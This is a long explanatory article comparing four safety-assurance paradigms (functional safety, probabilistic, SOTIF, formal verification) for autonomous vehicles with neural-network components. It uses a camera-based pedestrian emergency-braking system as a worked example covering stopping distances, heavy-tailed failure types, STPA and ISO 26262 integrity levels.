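# Four safety paradigms for autonomous systems with learned components

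## The four paradigms and the braking system used as the example

Safety assurance is the engineering work of showing that a system is acceptably safe before people depend on it. It developed around aircraft, reactors, railways and cars, whose makers could state what each part was supposed to do. It is harder to apply to driverless cars and other autonomous systems because some of their most important parts are learned components, whose behaviour a computer derives from data rather than from rules written by engineers.

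Engineers use four main paradigms to argue that autonomous systems with learned components are safe. Functional safety means preventing and controlling faults. The probabilistic paradigm relies on estimates of how often harm occurs. Safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) involves searching for conditions in which a system causes harm without any fault. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a specified kind of unsafe behaviour cannot happen. The four differ in what they count as a failure and what they accept as evidence, but all have trouble with systems when nobody can list every way they might fail.

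### Harm, hazard, risk and failure

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) define most of the vocabulary. Electropedia, the IEC's online dictionary, defines harm as physical injury or damage to persons, property or livestock (*harm*, 2013). The IEC defines a hazard as a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. Hard braking without cause is a hazard that carries little risk on an empty road but a good deal with a lorry close behind.

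Some risk always remains after all safety measures have been taken, and this is called the residual risk. The car standards therefore require the absence of unreasonable risk, not of all risk. The SOTIF standard ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) defines unreasonable risk as risk judged unacceptable in its context "according to valid societal moral concepts". This definition doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable, and engineers cannot decide that alone. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, calls for companies, regulators and the public to be included in the discussion.

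Failures come in two kinds. A random hardware failure results from wear or other physical degradation and happens at an unpredictable time, for example when a solder joint in the camera cracks after four winters. Ladkin (2018) described this kind in *Systematic and random error in systems*, a post to a mailing list of safety engineers: "It means that your kit breaks." A systematic failure follows deterministically from a cause in the design, manufacture, documentation or operating procedures, and only a change there removes it. If a programmer confuses metres with feet, every car of that model has the error when it leaves the factory, and so does any replacement part. In IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, every failure that is not a random hardware failure counts as systematic.

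Engineers can measure the rates at which large numbers of components wear out. IEC 61508 states that these rates allow reasonably accurate prediction, but that systematic failures cannot be predicted this accurately because the events that lead to them are hard to foresee.

The operational design domain, a term specific to automated driving, is the set of conditions in which the makers intend the system to work, such as the roads, speeds, weather and light. ISO also counts the state of the car as a condition, including what its sensors can perceive.

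### The braking system

The example is a driverless car whose operational design domain is city streets by day at up to 50 km/h (about 14 m/s). A neural network processes each image from a single forward camera to detect whether a person is in the car's path and estimate how far away they are. Conventional, hand-written code uses this output to brake at 6 m/s² when the person is close enough to require it.

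No driver is ready to take over. This is Level 4 on the driving automation scale that ISO uses, where the system must handle its own failures within a limited domain. A driver would be of little help anyway. Rueß and Burton (2022), who also use emergency braking as their running example in *Safe AI*, note that it requires reaction times well below what humans can manage.

A car travelling at speed v and braking at a constant rate a needs v²/2a metres to stop. Here that is 14²/(2 × 6), or 16.3 metres, and the stop takes 2.3 seconds. Every tenth of a second before the brakes act adds 1.4 metres. If the network doesn't detect a pedestrian until she is 12 metres away and the brakes then act at once, the car hits her at √(14² − 2 × 6 × 12), or about 7.2 m/s (26 km/h). If it doesn't detect her until she is 8 metres away, the car hits her at 10 m/s (36 km/h). So a network that eventually detects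 the pedestrian can still be dangerous, and a report with the wrong distance can do the same damage as a late one.

The system has two hazards. It may brake too late or not at all, and hit someone. It may also brake hard without cause, so that the car behind runs into it. Reducing one hazard tends to increase the other. Networks of this kind usually attach a confidence score to each box they draw around a possible person, and engineers choose the score above which the system acts on a detection. If they lower that threshold, the car misses fewer people but brakes more often for things that aren't people, such as shadows.

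Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) built a system much like this one in simulation, a pedestrian emergency brake that uses a camera and a neural network. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* presents the complete safety case for the network, which is the structured argument, supported by evidence, that the network is acceptably safe for a stated use. The team found that the formula they used to choose among trained networks contained the essential trade-offs, so everyone on the team had to agree on it. Although they kept the operational design domain as small as they could, the safety case was still large, with 34 separate pieces of evidence.

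The example excludes deliberate attacks, such as stickers designed to fool the camera. ISO also excludes them from the SOTIF standard and covers them under cybersecurity.

### What the network learns

A neural network is a long calculation that uses many adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn the pixel values of an image into an answer. Engineers usually train a network like the one in the car by supervised learning. People first label a large collection of images by drawing a box around each pedestrian. A training program then runs an image through the network, compares the answer with the label, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this many times over the whole collection. When the network performs well enough on separate test images, the engineers freeze the weights and install it in the car.

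Nobody ever states what a person looks like. The braking code, by contrast, has written requirements, for example that it must command 6 m/s² within a set number of milliseconds of a report, and a tester can check the code against them. The National Academies concluded that for a learned component, the training examples take the place of the written specification. They are always an incomplete specification, since nobody can collect every image a camera might deliver. Engineers have to assume that an image between two training images will get an answer between theirs.

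Sometimes the network has learned something else. Researchers found that one system for telling bears from dogs was relying on the snow in the background. No requirement called for this or ruled it out. It isn't obvious how to write the missing requirement, because nobody knows how to translate "there is a person in the image" into conditions on pixels. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) describes the same gap in terms of the system's objectives, which nobody has directly defined when a system learns from examples. An inspector can read every weight in the braking network but has no written requirement to compare them with.

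### Four ways to argue that it is safe

Functional safety came to cars from industrial control. ISO adapted IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, to road vehicles as ISO 26262 in 2011. The second edition is ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018). In this paradigm, a failure is a malfunction, which means that a part or its software departs from what the designers intended. In the example, the camera may stop working, or a message may get lost between the network and the braking code. The evidence is largely a record of disciplined work. Engineers analyse the hazards, assign each an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) that sets how strict development must be, build in mechanisms that catch faults, and document the tests and reviews. They then claim that malfunctions leave no unreasonable risk.

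The probabilistic paradigm comes from aviation and nuclear engineering, and it counts any harmful event as a failure, whatever the cause. The evidence is either the number of harmful events over a given number of hours or kilometres, or failure rates for single parts that analysts combine into a rate for the whole. The claim is a number, ideally with a confidence level. Commercial jets had a fatality risk of 0.11 per million flights in 2022, which the National Academies equate to one person flying every day for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. For driverless cars, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, put human driving at about one death per million hours. They thought society would want machines to be a thousand times safer, or 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour. The factor of a thousand is their own judgement, inspired by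 airbags and aviation standards. A claim about the braking system might be that it misses fewer than one in a given number of pedestrians, with 95 per cent confidence.

SOTIF is much newer. ISO issued a first specification in 2019 and the full standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, in June 2022, then marked it for revision in October 2025. ISO 26262 ties hazards to "malfunctioning" behaviour, and ISO 21448 adopts that definition but replaces "malfunctioning" with "hazardous". A failure is now a functional insufficiency, which means that either the specification left something out or the system is not capable enough for the situation. The insufficiency does no harm until a triggering condition, such as low sun in the camera, activates it. ISO's own example is an emergency brake that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and stops the car on a highway. Engineers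 gather evidence by searching for triggering conditions through analysis, simulation and driving, both in scenarios they know to be hazardous and in ones they have yet to discover. They then claim that the residual risk meets an acceptance criterion they set beforehand.

Formal verification comes from computer science, where researchers in the late 1960s began to prove programs correct instead of only testing them. A failure is a violation of a mathematically stated property, and the evidence is a proof that the property holds in every case the mathematical model allows. Rueß and Burton write the claim for emergency braking as EB(S) ⊆ S, where S is a set of states known to be safe. This means that if the car starts to brake in a state in S, it stays in S.

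In the braking example, let S contain every state in which the distance d to a stationary person is at least v²/12, the stopping distance when braking at 6 m/s². After x metres of braking, v² has fallen by 12x, so the stopping distance and the distance to the person have both fallen by x. A car that begins in S therefore stays in S as it brakes, and it stops at or before the point where the person stands. This proof is complete and has no exceptions, but it relies on the true distance, and the braking code has only the network's output.

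### Functional and nominal safety

In a section they added to their 2017 paper in October 2018, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues distinguished functional safety, which concerns hardware failures and software bugs, from nominal safety, which concerns whether the car makes safe decisions when its hardware and software work without error. The distinction gave the car industry a short way to explain why functional safety is not enough, since a functionally safe car can still make unsafe decisions.

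The braking car is heading into the sun on a December afternoon when a woman steps off the kerb and glare washes out her outline. The camera delivers an image that is within its specification, and the processor carries out every multiplication correctly. The output is "no person". The message arrives intact, and the braking code does nothing, as its requirements specify. The self-tests find no fault because there is none. Replacing every component with a new one of the same type would not change the result in the same light.

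ISO had deliberately left such cases out of functional safety. The first edition, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2011), excluded the nominal performance of electrical and electronic systems from its scope, and ISO 21448 states that the ISO 26262 series assumes the intended functionality is safe. That assumption is fair for an airbag, which engineers have well-tried ways to design and test, but the safety of the braking network's intended functionality is most of what its safety argument must establish.

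Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues were thinking mainly of decisions in traffic. In one of their examples, a car surrounded by other cars can do nothing to guarantee that none of them will hit it, and a rule against ever getting into that position would prevent it from driving at all. They therefore define safe driving as never causing an accident, and look for a proof that the planning software meets this definition. They treat sensing errors separately, using statistics. In the braking example, however, the decision is trivial, since the car should brake if somebody is there, and nearly all the danger comes from perception. McDermid and colleagues divide the problem more clearly for this purpose. One analysis covers errors in the system's picture of its surroundings, including the case of the woman in the glare, and another covers decisions that would be wrong even if that picture were perfect.

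### Where the borders blur

The paradigms use some of each other's methods. Functional safety uses probabilities for hardware, and ISO 26262 contains target values for random failures. SOTIF procedures also use probabilistic reasoning. An acceptance criterion may be one accident per so many kilometres, which engineers derive from traffic statistics, and the matching validation target may be an endurance run of so many hours without hazardous behaviour.

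The line between SOTIF and functional safety is also blurry. The missed pedestrian looks like a systematic failure under the IEC's definition, because the same image produces the same wrong answer every time and only a design change, such as retraining, will fix it. ISO concedes that one could interpret functional insufficiencies as systematic faults, but it separates the two because they call for different measures.

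This reading is a problem for the probabilistic paradigm, because IEC 61508 says that the rate of systematic failures cannot be accurately quantified, and how often the network misses people is such a rate. A reasonable reply is that misses still occur at some rate per hour of driving, because the images vary even though the network's answer to a given image is fixed. But that rate depends on the mix of streets, seasons and light.

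## Deciding whether the ways of failing can be listed

Nobody can list every combination of street, season and light that the braking car will meet. How much this matters depends on the safety argument. The failure surface of a system is the set of all conditions under which it behaves unsafely. It is enumerable if engineers can list those conditions, one by one or in classes, well enough to address each. The cable between the camera and the processor has an enumerable failure surface because engineers can list its failures (a break, a short circuit, a late or corrupted message) and have a remedy for each.

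Before they choose a paradigm, engineers can ask three questions about each part of the system:

1. Do its inputs fall into a manageable number of classes, with the same behaviour throughout each class?
2. Have new kinds of trouble stopped turning up?
3. Can somebody state the correct behaviour in advance, in terms that a tester can check?

If any answer is no, the ways of failing cannot all be listed as things stand. It still matters which answer is no, because a safety argument may hold despite one of these obstacles but fail because of another.

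### Too many inputs, unknown situations, no specification

A greyscale image of only 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 pixels with 256 possible values each, so there are 256^10,000, or about 10^24,082, possible images. A camera that took 30 images a second for a century would produce about 10^11 images.

The number of possible images matters less than it seems to, because nearly all of them are static that no street will ever produce, and the hand-written braking code also has far more possible inputs than anyone could try. Testers of such code divide the inputs into classes. Either the person is within the stopping distance or she isn't, and the code treats all cases on one side of that boundary alike, so testers can learn a lot from a few tests on each side and at the boundary. Nobody knows where the network's boundaries are. In the talk *Software Risk and Autonomy*, Koopman (2018), a Carnegie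 Mellon engineer who specialises in the safety of self-driving cars, described learned perception as brittle under blur, defocus and haze. Testers therefore can't assume that the network will give the same answer for two images that look alike to them.

A smaller image would not solve the separate problem of unknown situations. Koopman's team once found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because it had not been trained in rain or in construction zones, where people wear yellow. A list of dangerous conditions written beforehand would have had to include clothing colour. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (Koopman, 2026) points out that a new situation can also consist entirely of familiar things. A pedestrian may rest a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, or a road worker may hold up a stop sign on a pole. Both scenes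 contain a person, a pole and a stop sign, but in the second the car must wait until the worker turns the sign round.

Engineers would still lack a specification even if they had seen every situation. People can usually judge a particular image once they see it, which is why labelling works without written rules. But in some cases even people can't easily tell whether the network should report a person, such as when two men carry a mannequin across the road or a woman on the kerb has one foot over the edge. Somebody has to decide how to treat these cases, because more data will not settle them.

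### What each paradigm can tolerate

| Paradigm | Too many inputs | Unknown situations | No specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional safety | Manageable if the inputs form classes | Serious, because the analysis starts from known hazards and situations | Serious, because testers have nothing to check against |
| Probabilistic, testing the whole system | Harmless | Tolerable if they occur in testing as often as in service | Tolerable if people can recognise harm when it happens |
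| SOTIF | Manageable, because engineers work with scenarios, not pixels | The main object of the search | Partly tolerable, since a missing requirement is one of the things to look for |
| Formal verification | Harmless in principle, costly for networks | Serious, because a proof covers only what is in the model | Fatal, because there is no property to prove |

The number of possible inputs is the least serious problem. A random sample of 10,000 images estimates the network's miss rate about equally well whether it is drawn from a million images or from 10^24,082. A proof can even cover infinitely many cases, as the stopping-distance proof does for every speed and distance.

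The lack of a specification is a serious problem even for functional safety, a paradigm about faults. Its development process follows a V-model, in which engineers write requirements in increasing detail and then match each level with tests. As Koopman and Wagner noted in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, the network has training examples instead of written requirements, so there are no requirements to match its tests to.

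The probabilistic paradigm can do without a list of failures only when engineers measure the failure rate of the whole system. If they calculate it from the parts, they need one. In a fault tree, for example, analysts work down from an unwanted event to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it, and any failure they leave out is missing from the calculated rate. Khlaaf (2023) adds in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that such techniques assume random hardware failures, so they do little to uncover the design problems that cause systematic failures.

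In the braking car, the cable and the braking code pass all three questions. The network clearly fails the first and the third. The second is harder to answer because it depends on situations the car has not yet encountered.

### Ten kinds of surprise or a hundred thousand

Engineers who can't list the dangerous situations beforehand can try to find them by driving until something goes wrong, fixing it, and driving on. In June 2018 Koopman argued in a blog post, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, that this process might never produce an acceptably safe car. The reason is that the danger may have a heavy tail, meaning that much of it comes from a huge number of situations, each very rare.

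Suppose the braking car meets a dangerous surprise once every 10,000 hours. In one case there are 10 types of surprise, each occurring once per 100,000 hours, and in another there are 100,000 types, each occurring once per 10⁹ hours. The total rate is 10⁻⁴ per hour in both cases, so the two cars start with identical records. Engineers then drive each car for a million hours and fix every type perfectly the first time they see it.

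If a type of failure occurs at random with rate λ, the probability that it has not appeared after t hours is e^(−λt). With N such types, the expected combined rate of those not yet seen is Nλe^(−λt).

In the world with 10 types, λt is 10 and e⁻¹⁰ is about 4.5 × 10⁻⁵. The expected rate falls from 10⁻⁴ to about 4.5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. This is an average, and the likely outcome is better, since there is a 99.95 per cent chance that the engineers have found all ten types.

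In the world with 100,000 types, λt is only 0.001, so the car keeps about 99.9 per cent of its original rate, even though the engineers have made about 100 fixes, ten times as many as their colleagues. Halving the rate would take 690 million hours, or 95 years for a fleet of 1,000 cars driving 20 hours a day.

In the 2018 talk, Koopman compared a car that faces 100 types of surprise with one that faces 100,000. After a billion miles of testing, the second car had improved from one surprise per million miles to one per 1.01 million.

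Software engineers have a guarantee that holds in either world. *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1996) shows that the expected failure rate after t hours is at most N/(et), where N is the number of faults at the start. A frequent fault has probably caused a failure by then, and a very rare one adds little to the rate. A single fault contributes the most, 1/(et), when its own failure rate λ is 1/t. After a million hours, the bound is 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ per hour for 10 faults. For 100,000 faults it is 0.037 per hour, which is useless because it is more than 300 times the car's initial failure rate. The guarantee therefore depends on N, which nobody knows for the network.

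The arithmetic also assumes that every correction works and that removing one fault leaves the others unchanged, as *A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (2013) states for the bound. Retraining may violate both assumptions. Koopman warns that new training data sometimes fails to fix the problem it was meant to fix, and because training changes weights that the whole network shares, it can also make correct answers wrong.

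However, one fix may remove many types of failure. A network that learns from one woman in a yellow raincoat, for example, may also improve on yellow jackets and yellow umbrellas. If each fix in the larger world removed 100 related types, the failure rate would fall by about 10 per cent in a million hours. If each removed 10,000, the larger world would behave like the smaller one. The dispute is therefore more about how far each fix generalises than about how strange the world is.

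Whether driving really has such a tail is uncertain, and Koopman put a question mark after the words on the slide. The evidence from neighbouring fields is suggestive. In ordinary software, many faults have low failure rates and only a few have high ones, according to *A Software Reliability Model Based on a Geometric Sequence of Failure Rates* (2016). For traffic, *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) fits one heavy-tailed formula to data from several continents, including rare safety-critical events. But that formula describes how vehicles behave rather than how many kinds of surprise there are, and a single kind of event could produce extreme behaviour.

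Engineers can check their own records for a long tail of rare failure types. If there are only 10 types, nine or ten will have appeared by 300,000 hours and almost no new ones will follow, whereas if there are 100,000, a new one will still appear every 10,000 hours. A falling total failure rate is weaker evidence than whether new types keep appearing. If half the danger came from a set of 10 types and half from a set of 100,000, the total rate would drop by nearly half in the first 300,000 hours and then level off. SOTIF engineers can use the appearance of new types to estimate the share of conditions they haven't seen.

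### Why rare events are hard to learn from

The events that matter for safety are so rare that most of the available data contains almost no information about them, which hampers training as well as testing. Liu and Feng (2022) named this problem in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*.

They distinguish this from the older curse of dimensionality, in which the data needed grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe a situation. Covering ten levels of each quantity takes a million samples for six quantities and a trillion for twelve. Rarity causes trouble even when there are few quantities. If one face of a coin comes up once in a million throws, it takes millions of throws to estimate that rate.

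Liu and Feng's main result concerns how a training program adjusts the weights. The program estimates the best direction by averaging over many examples. If only a fraction ρ of them are critical, meaning that they bear on dangerous events, the rest add noise. Liu and Feng assume that each ordinary example contributes about as much as each critical one. The variance of the estimate is then at least 1/ρ times what it would be if the program used only the critical examples. When one example in a million is critical, the program needs a million times as much data for the same precision.

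The obvious remedy is to train on the critical examples alone, but someone has to identify them first. Liu and Feng point out that the program has to learn from near misses in which the car did the right thing, as well as from crashes.

The two curses also make each other worse. In importance sampling, engineers simulate a world where dangerous events are more common than in reality, then correct the results for the difference. But the variance of the estimates can grow exponentially with the number of quantities, and most such methods for driverless cars work only in simple scenarios. Deep learning works well with many quantities but poorly with rare events.

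### What an incomplete list does to a risk estimate

The same difficulty has come up for AI systems far more general than a braking network. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to estimate the risks of the most advanced models, mainly their misuse in cyberattacks and in making weapons of mass destruction. They found that classical risk assessment assumes analysts can broadly identify and specify the ways of failing in advance. Nuclear and aerospace engineers usually can, but the assumption fits poorly for a general-purpose model working in an open-ended environment.

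The experts also noted that an analysis covering only some scenarios tends to give a lower bound on the risk, whereas a safety claim needs an upper bound. In the world with 100,000 types, an analyst who knew 100 of them and added up their rates would get 10⁻⁷ per hour, when the true figure is a thousand times higher.

Ways of failing are much easier to list for a braking car than for a general-purpose model, because the car has one task and an operational design domain. Khlaaf argues that without defined operating conditions, an AI system has so many possible uses that its risks become intractable to evaluate. The domain shortens the list of dangerous situations but doesn't complete it, since even "city streets by day at up to 50 km/h" includes yellow raincoats and low sun.

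### Listing hazards instead of causes

Engineers may not need to list every cause of failure, because the many possible causes lead to only a few hazards at the level of the whole vehicle. A car can fail to detect a pedestrian for countless reasons, but the result is always that it brakes too late or not at all.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) makes use of this. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in the *STPA Handbook*, begin with the losses that people want to prevent and the states of the whole system that could lead to them. They advise keeping to about seven to ten such hazards. Analysts then draw the system as a set of control loops, showing which controller gives which commands and what information it gets back. In the car, the braking code commands the brakes and relies on the network for its picture of the road. Next, the analysts ask when each command would be unsafe. There are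 only four ways, a list that Leveson and Thomas call provably complete. With a person standing 16.3 metres ahead of the car, or nobody there at all, they look like this:

- The controller doesn't give the command. The car never brakes and hits the person at 50 km/h.
- The controller gives it when it shouldn't. The car brakes hard on a clear road with a lorry close behind.
- The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order. The car brakes half a second late and hits the person at 33 km/h.
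- The command stops too soon or lasts too long. The car releases the brakes after one second and hits the person at 29 km/h.

These entries name no causes, so they cover glare, the yellow raincoat, a cracked solder joint and any cause nobody has thought of yet. Engineers can turn each entry into a constraint, for example that the car must brake whenever a person is within its stopping distance. This is progress, because it gives them something definite to design for even though the list of causes remains incomplete.

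However, this completeness doesn't extend to the circumstances that make a command unsafe, and in the last step analysts have to go back to listing causes. In one of the handbook's examples, an aircraft's automatic brakes fail to engage because the signal that it has landed never arrives. The possible reasons include wheels skimming over a wet runway, a crosswind landing and failed sensors, and the list ends with "Etc." In *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, Thomas (2023) set out to give this step a formal structure, so that analysts could find gaps and the result would depend less on who did the work. In *Developing STPA Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) sorted the scenarios into four classes according to where in the control loop the problem lies. These classes help analysts look in the right places, but they can't supply the specific causes.

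A learned component makes the last step harder. When one network drives a car from camera to steering, analysts usually draw the car as a single black box. *UniSTPA* (2025) criticises this practice, which leaves them little structure to examine. It proposes dividing the system into layers and analysing its development as well as its operation. The braking car already separates perception from braking, so its analysts can trace a missed pedestrian to the network, but they can't list the images that cause the miss.

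To prevent a hazard whatever its cause, the car must detect it without relying on the part that failed. A radar that reported any solid object within 16 metres could detect the woman in the glare. The example car has no such second source, so even if its engineers list the hazard, the car has no way to detect it when it occurs.

### When the list of hazards is itself incomplete

The short list may have gaps too. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) criticise the car standards for defining safety largely in terms of hazards that somebody has identified. In practice, they write, engineers using ISO 26262 deem a system safe once they have analysed each hazard and reduced its risk to a reasonable level. The standard doesn't explicitly require them to consider the system's total risk. ISO 21448 allows for unknown dangerous scenarios, but relies on developers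 finding enough of them before release, which may not be possible if the distribution of scenarios has a heavy tail.

The clearest example of a failure that a list can miss is a robotaxi that stops because it can't continue safely and blocks a fire engine. The two hazards listed for the braking car, braking too late and braking without cause, don't include this. A stationary car counts as a success in the stopping-distance proof and in an analysis that considers only collisions. STPA can cover this failure, since Leveson and Thomas let the people affected decide which losses count and expect later steps to reveal new hazards, but somebody has to think of asking the fire service.

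Koopman and Widen propose to define acceptable safety as meeting a set of safety constraints and showing this with a safety case. A constraint is any limit on risk, or on other aspects of the system, that comes from the requirements of the people affected. Keeping the overall risk reasonable would normally be one constraint among several. Another might require the car to clear the lane for a fire engine with its siren on, however low the software estimates the collision risk to be. They also imagine a technology that halves total road deaths but doubles the number of pedestrians killed. It would reduce total risk, but a constraint on the risk to pedestrians could rule it out.

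They also remove the words "in a given environment" from the definition of a safety case. A driverless car has no human driver to notice when conditions have become too bad to continue, so it has to detect that it has left its operational design domain.

The new definition captures harms that a sum of risks would miss, but it doesn't let engineers list every way of failing. They must also list the constraints, and Koopman and Widen expect some requirements to come from court rulings that don't exist yet. They therefore treat gaps as inevitable and continue safety engineering throughout the system's life, using feedback from the road and continual updates. This approach is sensible for a missing rule about fire engines, which engineers can write once and apply to every car. For rare perception failures, feedback from the road has the same statistical limits as testing, and a hundred fixes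 may remove only a thousandth of the danger.

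## Assigning an integrity level and following the functional-safety process

Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard, set a goal to prevent it, and develop every part that serves the goal as strictly as the rating requires. This process works for the hand-written braking code, but for the neural network it works only up to the point where the engineers have to write software requirements.

### Rating the hazards

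Engineers start with a hazard analysis and risk assessment, in which they combine each hazard with a driving situation and rate the combination on three scales. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, describe them as follows:

- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries that the victim may not survive).
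- Exposure runs from E1 (very low probability) to E4 (high probability). It concerns how often the car is in the situation, whether or not anything fails.
- Controllability runs from C0 (generally controllable) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

Suppose the car doesn't brake for a pedestrian and hits her at 50 km/h. She may not survive, so the severity is S3. A car in a city meets people on almost every trip, which makes the exposure E4. Nobody in the car can take over, so the controllability is C3. ISO's table assigns ASIL D, the highest level, only to this combination.

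Adding the three numbers reproduces all 36 entries in the table. A sum of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Any lower sum gives QM (quality management), which means ISO 26262 requires no special safety measures.

| Event | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Sum | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No braking for a pedestrian, no driver | S3 | E4 | C3 | 10 | D |
| The same, with a driver who can normally intervene | S3 | E4 | C2 | 9 | C |
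| The same, with a driver who can easily intervene | S3 | E4 | C1 | 8 | B |
| Hard braking without cause, lorry close behind, no driver | S2 | E3 | C3 | 8 | B |

The first three rows involve the same network, camera and pedestrian. A driver who can brake lowers the integrity level by one or two steps, so the network needs stricter development in a driverless car.

The ratings in the last row are more debatable. A team that expected the lorry to kill somebody would choose S3 and arrive at C. Abbaspour and colleagues rate some types of unintended braking C and some types of unwanted deceleration D. The network needs D either way, because it also has to prevent the first hazard.

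Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that the controllability classes presuppose an attentive driver, so engineers can't apply them directly at Level 4. Always choosing C3 is cautious, but it ignores how good a car's backup system is. They propose rating how reliably the car can hand over to a fallback system that brings it to a safe stop in time, from T0 for a seamless transfer to T3 for none. The rating would depend on measured success under stated conditions, since a fallback that should work in theory may fail when, for example, the hard shoulder is blocked. This would help with faults the car detects, such as a failed camera, but not when glare hides the woman on the kerb, because the car detects no problem and so never starts the handover.

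### A QM rating with a hazard behind it

A rating can also be so low that the process ends there. Abbaspour and colleagues, who work at Qualcomm, analysed hands-off driving, which steers the car on suitable motorways while the driver remains responsible. A perception module decides whether the car is on such a road. In their scenario, the module mistakes an ordinary road beside the motorway for the motorway and offers the feature to the driver, who accepts. The car then computes a wrong path, leaves its lane and hits something.

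Under ISO 26262, they rated this event S2, E2 and C2. The sum is 6, which gives QM, so the event needs no safety measures under that standard. They then assessed essentially the same event under the SOTIF standard and again found S2 and C2. SOTIF doesn't use exposure at this step and requires engineers to assess the residual risk whenever severity and controllability are both above zero, so the event needs further investigation.

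The paper justifies the QM rating on the grounds that the driver is responsible for using the feature only where it is suitable. But the C2 rating already accounts for the driver, and the QM result depends just as much on the low exposure rating. With E3 the event would have been ASIL A, and with E4 it would have been ASIL B. The driver is also a doubtful safeguard because, as the paper notes, drivers may not know which conditions the feature needs.

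The study shows that a QM component can cause a serious accident without any fault. It only assumes, for the sake of the example, that the risk exceeds the acceptance criterion. The requirements it derives are also illustrative. One allows a single false classification of the road per ten hours, and the sample target is one undesired event, such as a collision, per million kilometres. At 100 km/h, ten hours is 1,000 km, so meeting the target requires that at most one false classification in a thousand leads to such an event. The study gives no evidence for that ratio.

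The same gap exists at ASIL D, since the braking network can miss the woman in the glare without any malfunction.

### From a safety goal to a tested line of code

For each hazardous event with an ASIL, engineers write a safety goal and break it down until a programmer can implement it. For the braking code, the chain might look like this:

1. Safety goal (ASIL D): the car brakes in time whenever a person is in its path.
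2. System requirement: perception reports the distance to any such person, and the braking function stops the car before reaching them.
3. Software requirement: the code commands 6 m/s² when the reported distance is v²/12 or less, leaving aside an allowance for delays.
4. Code: a single comparison between the two distances.
5. Unit tests: at 14 m/s, the code must brake for a person at 16.3 metres and must not brake for one at 16.4 metres.

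Each requirement inherits the ASIL of the goal above it. Engineers also record the links between the steps so that an assessor can trace any line of code back to its requirement, goal and hazard. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) stresses that ISO 26262 explicitly requires this kind of evidence for individual software components as well as for the whole system.

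The level determines which techniques ISO recommends, how strongly it recommends them, and how independent the checking must be. At ASIL C, for example, ISO highly recommends that software degrade gracefully after an error. At ASIL D, it also highly recommends independent parallel redundancy, in which a second channel does the same job.

Redundancy can lower the integrity level that each part needs. ISO calls this ASIL decomposition, and *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026) describes it as a way to build a function with a high level from redundant, diverse parts with lower levels. Two sufficiently independent ASIL B channels can together satisfy an ASIL D requirement. The braking car has only one camera and one network, so its engineers cannot split the requirement this way.

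### Failure rates for hardware, process for software

ISO 26262 sets a numerical target for random hardware failures. At ASIL D, the rate at which they violate the safety goal must be below 10⁻⁸ per hour. For a fleet of 1,000 cars each driving 20 hours a day, that is less than one such failure in nearly 14 years.

Engineers reach the target partly with self-tests. If the camera and processor together failed dangerously 10⁻⁶ times per hour, the self-tests would have to catch more than 99 per cent of those failures before they did harm. The percentage caught is called the diagnostic coverage. Engineers check it by injecting faults, for example by forcing a memory bit to the wrong value. *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026) says that diagnostic coverage often decides whether a chip complies with its ASIL, and that injecting every possible fault into a complex chip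 would cost too much.

*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) explains that functional-safety standards apply their probability targets only to random hardware faults and treat every software fault as systematic. For software, engineers assume that sufficiently rigorous development makes the residual risk acceptable. A car could therefore meet the 10⁻⁸ target even if its network missed one pedestrian in a hundred, because the misses would not be hardware failures.

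IEC 61508 divides the problem in the same way. It typically assigns one of four safety integrity levels (SILs), SIL 1 to SIL 4, to a function that protects people from a machine, such as a light barrier that stops a press when somebody reaches in. If people rarely trigger the function, the target is a probability of failure per demand, which for SIL 4 is between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴. With one demand a year and a probability of 10⁻⁴, the barrier would fail to stop the press about once in 10,000 years. For functions in continuous use, the SIL 4 target is between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour.

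SILs and ASILs don't convert exactly. A SIL specifies how much protection a safety function must provide, while an ASIL comes from rating what happens when a vehicle function malfunctions. The light barrier is also separate from the press, whereas the braking network is part of the system that drives the car.

Adler and Klaes see two obstacles to extending either scheme with new measures for learned components that must be as effective as the old ones. First, the standards don't state how effective the old software measures are, so engineers have no level to match. Second, if engineers used the hardware targets instead, learned classifiers would fall well short of them. In 2022, such classifiers typically got between one in ten and one in a thousand cases wrong, while SIL 4 allows at most one in 10,000.

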